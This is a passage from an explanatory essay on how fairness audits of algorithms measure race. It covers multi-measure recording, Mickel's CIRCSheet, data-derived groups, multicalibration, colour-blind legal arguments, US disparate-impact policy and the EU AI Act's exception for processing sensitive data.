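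Civil rights law took over the categories that segregation had used, and Benthall and Haynes object that every new use makes those categories seem more natural. They support this with history, but they don't measure how much a fairness audit adds to this effect.

Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) raise a more practical objection in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*. They expect AI to disadvantage groups not named in any law. A model might treat people differently because of their web browser or apartment number, and an audit by race could miss this.

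### Record more than one kind of race

Hanna and colleagues recommend that researchers choose a measure of race that suits the harm they are studying, and collect several measures if they can. The table adapts their advice.

| What the researcher wants to study | Measure that may suit it |
|---|---|
| Voting and political attitudes | The identity a person gives in an open question |
| Rates of disease | The box a person ticks |
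| Racial profiling in the street | The race a stranger sees at a glance |
| Discrimination in housing or at work | The race people infer after hearing an accent or reading a surname |
| Errors in face recognition | Skin tone |

They leave genetic ancestry off the list because many geneticists object to calling it race. A researcher studying an inherited disease may still need to measure ancestry, but separately from race.

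The choice can change an audit's result. Suppose a property company wants to know whether its letting agents discriminate. Its applicants include 200 people who say they are Hispanic and 200 who say they are white and not Hispanic, all with similar finances. The agents assumed 80 of the Hispanic applicants were white. They approved 56 of those 80, 48 of the other 120 Hispanic applicants, and 140 of the 200 white applicants.

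| Race according to | Hispanic applicants approved | White applicants approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicants | 104 of 200 (52%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 18 points |
| The agents | 48 of 120 (40%) | 196 of 280 (70%) | 30 points |

Self-reports understate the discrimination here because they include people the agents thought were white. But the agents' impressions are useful only if the agents record them honestly, and an agent who has just turned somebody away for being Hispanic could write "white".

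Whichever measures a developer chooses, somebody using the data later needs to know about the choice. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes a form called a CIRCSheet for this purpose. It asks which categories a dataset has, how people came to be placed in them, which country they suit, how they treat people of mixed background, and what the developers know about the groups. Larkfield's form, with the questions shortened, might look like this:

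| Question | Larkfield's answer |
|---|---|
| What are the categories, and why these? | The seven groups on the 2024 federal list, so that others can compare the results with theirs |
| Who decides a person's category? | Applicants tick boxes, and agents record their own impression in a separate column |
| Can a person have more than one? | Yes. Tomás Romero ticked "Hispanic" and "American Indian", and the audit counts him in both groups |
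| Whom could the categories hide? | Black Hispanic applicants, unless an auditor looks separately at people who ticked both boxes |
| How could the records be wrong? | A fifth of applicants skipped the question, and the agents know about the audit |
| Could people use the data elsewhere? | Not safely. In Australia, for example, "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people |
| What do the developers know about the groups? | Three of the five grew up in the city, but none is Native American |
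| Whom did they consult? | A tenants' association, but no Native American organisation |

A researcher who reads this form would know not to merge the two columns, and would be cautious about any finding on Native Americans.

Mickel filled in a form for COMPAS, which scores people's risk of reoffending, but had to answer "unclear" or "unknown" to many of the questions. The form seems much more useful when the people who build a dataset complete it. Mickel discussed the form with academics in sociology, Black studies and Latinx studies, but did not test whether it changes what developers do. She warns that it will do less good if they treat it as a formality.

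She also tested how much the choice of groups matters by training the same simple classifier on COMPAS data from different mixes of racial groups, without giving it anyone's race. Overall accuracy stayed within one percentage point, but accuracy for Hispanic defendants ranged from 61.8 to 64.7 percent. Those percentages are consistent with a test group of about 102 people, so the range amounts to roughly three defendants. The false positive rate for Black defendants, a larger group, ranged from 34.8 to 41.6 percent, which is better evidence of a real effect. But some mixes contained many fewer people than others, which could explain part of the difference.

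Researchers who test face-analysis programs already use skin tone in place of race. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did so in their 2018 study *Gender Shades*, partly because they considered racial labels unstable. Hanna and colleagues report a marked shift towards this approach, but they warn against treating skin tone as if it were race. They also warn against measuring ever more facial features, which could revive the old belief that a face reveals character.

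More detailed records cost more to collect, divide people into smaller samples, and leave the company holding more sensitive facts about each person.

### Let the data find the groups

Benthall and Haynes want to measure segregation without first assigning people to races. The usual measure, the dissimilarity index, requires race labels:

D = ½ × Σ | wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B |

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black people in area i, and W and B are their totals across all areas. If Eastside has 90 Black residents and 10 white ones, and Westside has the reverse, D is 0.8, so 80 percent of either group would have to move for both areas to have the same mix.

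Their alternative works as follows:

1. List yes-or-no facts about each person that relate to appearance, social class and national origin.
2. Add up these facts for each neighbourhood.
3. Find the combination of facts on which the neighbourhoods differ most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis.
4. Score each person on that combination, and divide people into groups at some threshold.
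5. Use the groups in a fairness audit where race would normally go.

Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 residents each. In one, 80 people have dark skin, 70 rent their homes and 30 have a parent born abroad. In the other, the figures are 20, 30 and 30. The differences are 60, 40 and 0, so the combination gives dark skin three points, renting two and a foreign-born parent none. A dark-skinned renter scores 5, a dark-skinned owner 3, a light-skinned renter 2 and a light-skinned owner 0.

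With a threshold of 2.5, the method divides people by skin colour alone, but with a threshold of 4 it separates dark-skinned renters from everybody else. Somebody has to choose the threshold, the list of facts and the boundaries of the neighbourhoods.

The method's appeal is that its groups would fit local conditions and change as segregation changed. But Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested it when they proposed it. They suggest checking its groups against people's recorded races, so somebody would have to collect race labels at least once. They say a mismatch could mean that the method had failed, or that it had revealed a form of discrimination nobody had recognised. It is therefore hard to say what result would count against the method.

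Hanna and colleagues think it would be "a grave error" to replace race with groups like these, because people treat one another according to race. Groups based on housing may also be a poor guide to policing or hiring. And people would probably read them as races anyway, as customers of ancestry-testing companies do with their genetic results. The method could also reduce privacy by replacing a tick in a box with information about a person's face, income and origins.

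A better-developed technique, multicalibration, checks a model's accuracy in many overlapping groups. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018. A risk score is calibrated if, for example, about 20 percent of the people who receive a score of 20 percent turn out to have the disease. Multicalibration requires this within every subgroup in a chosen collection:

| P(outcome | in subgroup S, score = v) − v | ≤ α

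This must hold for every subgroup S in the collection and every score v, apart from combinations with very few people. The number α is the largest error the developers will accept.

Suppose a model gives 400 people a 20 percent risk of a disease. The table shows how many of them have it.

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Men | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
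| Total | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The score is exactly right for women, men, northerners and southerners, but ten points too low for northern women and southern men. If the collection includes these combinations, the procedure finds the error, raises the score for northern women to 30 percent, and continues until no subgroup is off by more than α. The model passes unchanged if the collection contains only the four broad groups.

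Developers therefore still choose which groups to check. If the data don't record race, developers can check racial groups only by using other facts, such as addresses. They also choose which outcome the model predicts, and multicalibration can't correct a poor choice, such as using medical costs to measure how much care patients need.

In 2020 Clalit, a large Israeli health organisation, began using a Covid-19 risk model that researchers had corrected with a multicalibration procedure. This shows that the technique is practical, though not that it can replace racial categories.

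### Stop recording race

Somin and Wilcox make a version of the colour-blind argument in *Proxy Discrimination in Public Contracting*. They work for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which brings cases against racial preferences. They argue that the American Constitution protects individuals, so a government must not treat anybody better or worse because of race, even to help a group that has suffered. They consider it equally unlawful to use a proxy to get the same racial result. They would rather governments supported small businesses through programmes open to everyone.

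They also argue that unequal results often have innocent causes. Cambodian Americans own many doughnut shops largely because one Cambodian entrepreneur succeeded in the business decades ago. Many Vietnamese Americans became manicurists partly because an actress with good nails visited a refugee camp in the 1970s.

Somin and Wilcox write about using race to award public contracts, not about recording it. The case for not recording it needs a further claim, that people who have racial statistics will be tempted to act on them. That claim has some support. Houston, for example, defines racial groups by ancestral origin and sets targets for the share of public contracts that should go to businesses owned by members of each group. Justice Scalia similarly complained in 2009 that disparate-impact liability puts "a racial thumb on the scales". Under that rule, a neutral practice can be unlawful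 because of its unequal results.

President Trump's executive order of April 2025 told agencies to stop using that rule "to the maximum degree possible". It also told them to reconsider pending cases and explore ways to override state laws. Banks and colleagues describe what followed:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the rule from its regulations for organisations that receive federal money.
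- In June 2026 the department's legal office declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidance on the rule unconstitutional.
- The same month, it concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not create disparate-impact liability at all.

The order concerns liability, so a company can still record race and test its models. The legal office's opinions don't bind courts, and Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991. But companies now have less reason to look for racial gaps. The proposals to end the federal count of workers by race and to drop race from the 2030 census would also give them less data to compare their own figures with.

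Acting on an audit may itself be legally risky. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better than Black ones. Banks and colleagues suggest that a court could apply the same reasoning to an employer who finds that a hiring model favours white applicants and retrains it to narrow the gap. The law professor Pauline Kim disagrees, arguing that correcting a model does not classify anybody by race. The question is unsettled, although in 2026 a Supreme Court majority referred to "our colorblind Constitution" for the first time.

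Many companies had stopped asking people their race long before the order. According to Andrus and Villeneuve's *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, most corporate legal teams advise against collecting racial data unless the law requires it. A company that discovers discrimination and has no plan to fix it may be easier to sue.

The best reply to the colour-blind position is that racial gaps can arise even if nobody records race, as in the benefits example. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, federal officials asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but most local and state records left it out. Andrus and Villeneuve recount that this omission largely hid the particular danger to Black, Indigenous and Latino people until the data improved.

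Somin and Wilcox are right that a gap doesn't prove discrimination, but someone has to measure the gap before anyone can find out whether discrimination caused it. Their argument is stronger against using race to make decisions than against recording it to check those decisions.

### What people do with stored labels

Possible misuse is a better reason not to keep racial records. Modern data, like Virginia's birth certificates, can be used for a purpose that nobody mentioned when it was collected.

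Andrus and Villeneuve give the example of PATTERN, a tool that the US government developed in 2019 from prisoners' demographic and criminal records. It was meant to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and suggest suitable programmes. In March 2020 officials told the Bureau of Prisons to start using it to help decide which prisoners could move to home confinement during the pandemic.

Government agencies also ask companies for personal data, and could use it to find people they want to detain or deport. Removing names helps, but someone can often still identify a person from the rest of the record. People who fear this may stop answering questions about themselves. After users learned that the dating app Grindr had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, many fewer of them disclosed it.

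Andrus and Villeneuve recommend that companies that collect such data should ask people for it for a specific, limited purpose, and check later whether those people still agree. In some cases, a company could learn about unfair treatment by interviewing a few people instead of building a database.

### What European law allows

The European Union treats data on racial or ethnic origin as a special category that organisations may process only in limited circumstances. Its AI Act of 2024 makes an exception that lets companies developing "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, process this data to detect and correct bias.

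The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened that exception in July 2026. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and those that develop or use other AI systems and models. The preamble mentions that tools that assess applications for public permits could unfairly shut some groups out of public services.

The law firm Cuatrecasas summarises the conditions in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Processing must be "strictly necessary", and other data, such as anonymised or invented records, must be inadequate for the task. The organisation must limit reuse, keep the data secure, and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the organisation must restrict access and onward sharing. An organisation must meet all of these conditions.

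The European Commission first proposed the weaker standard of "necessary". In January 2026, Europe's data protection authorities asked for strict necessity, and the final law includes it. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the campaign group EDRi still lists sensitive data among the areas where the new law "weakens or complicates safeguards".

The exception allows organisations to test for bias but doesn't require it. Developers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to look for bias in their data, but the same regulation postponed the rules for most of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

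Invented records are good enough for some audits but not others. A bank could use them to see how its model responds when only an applicant's surname changes, but not to find out how often the model refuses real applicants of Turkish origin. The bank would need real labels for that, and it would have to choose the ethnic groups itself. After it corrected the bias and deleted the labels, nobody could use them to check whether different groups would have given a different result.
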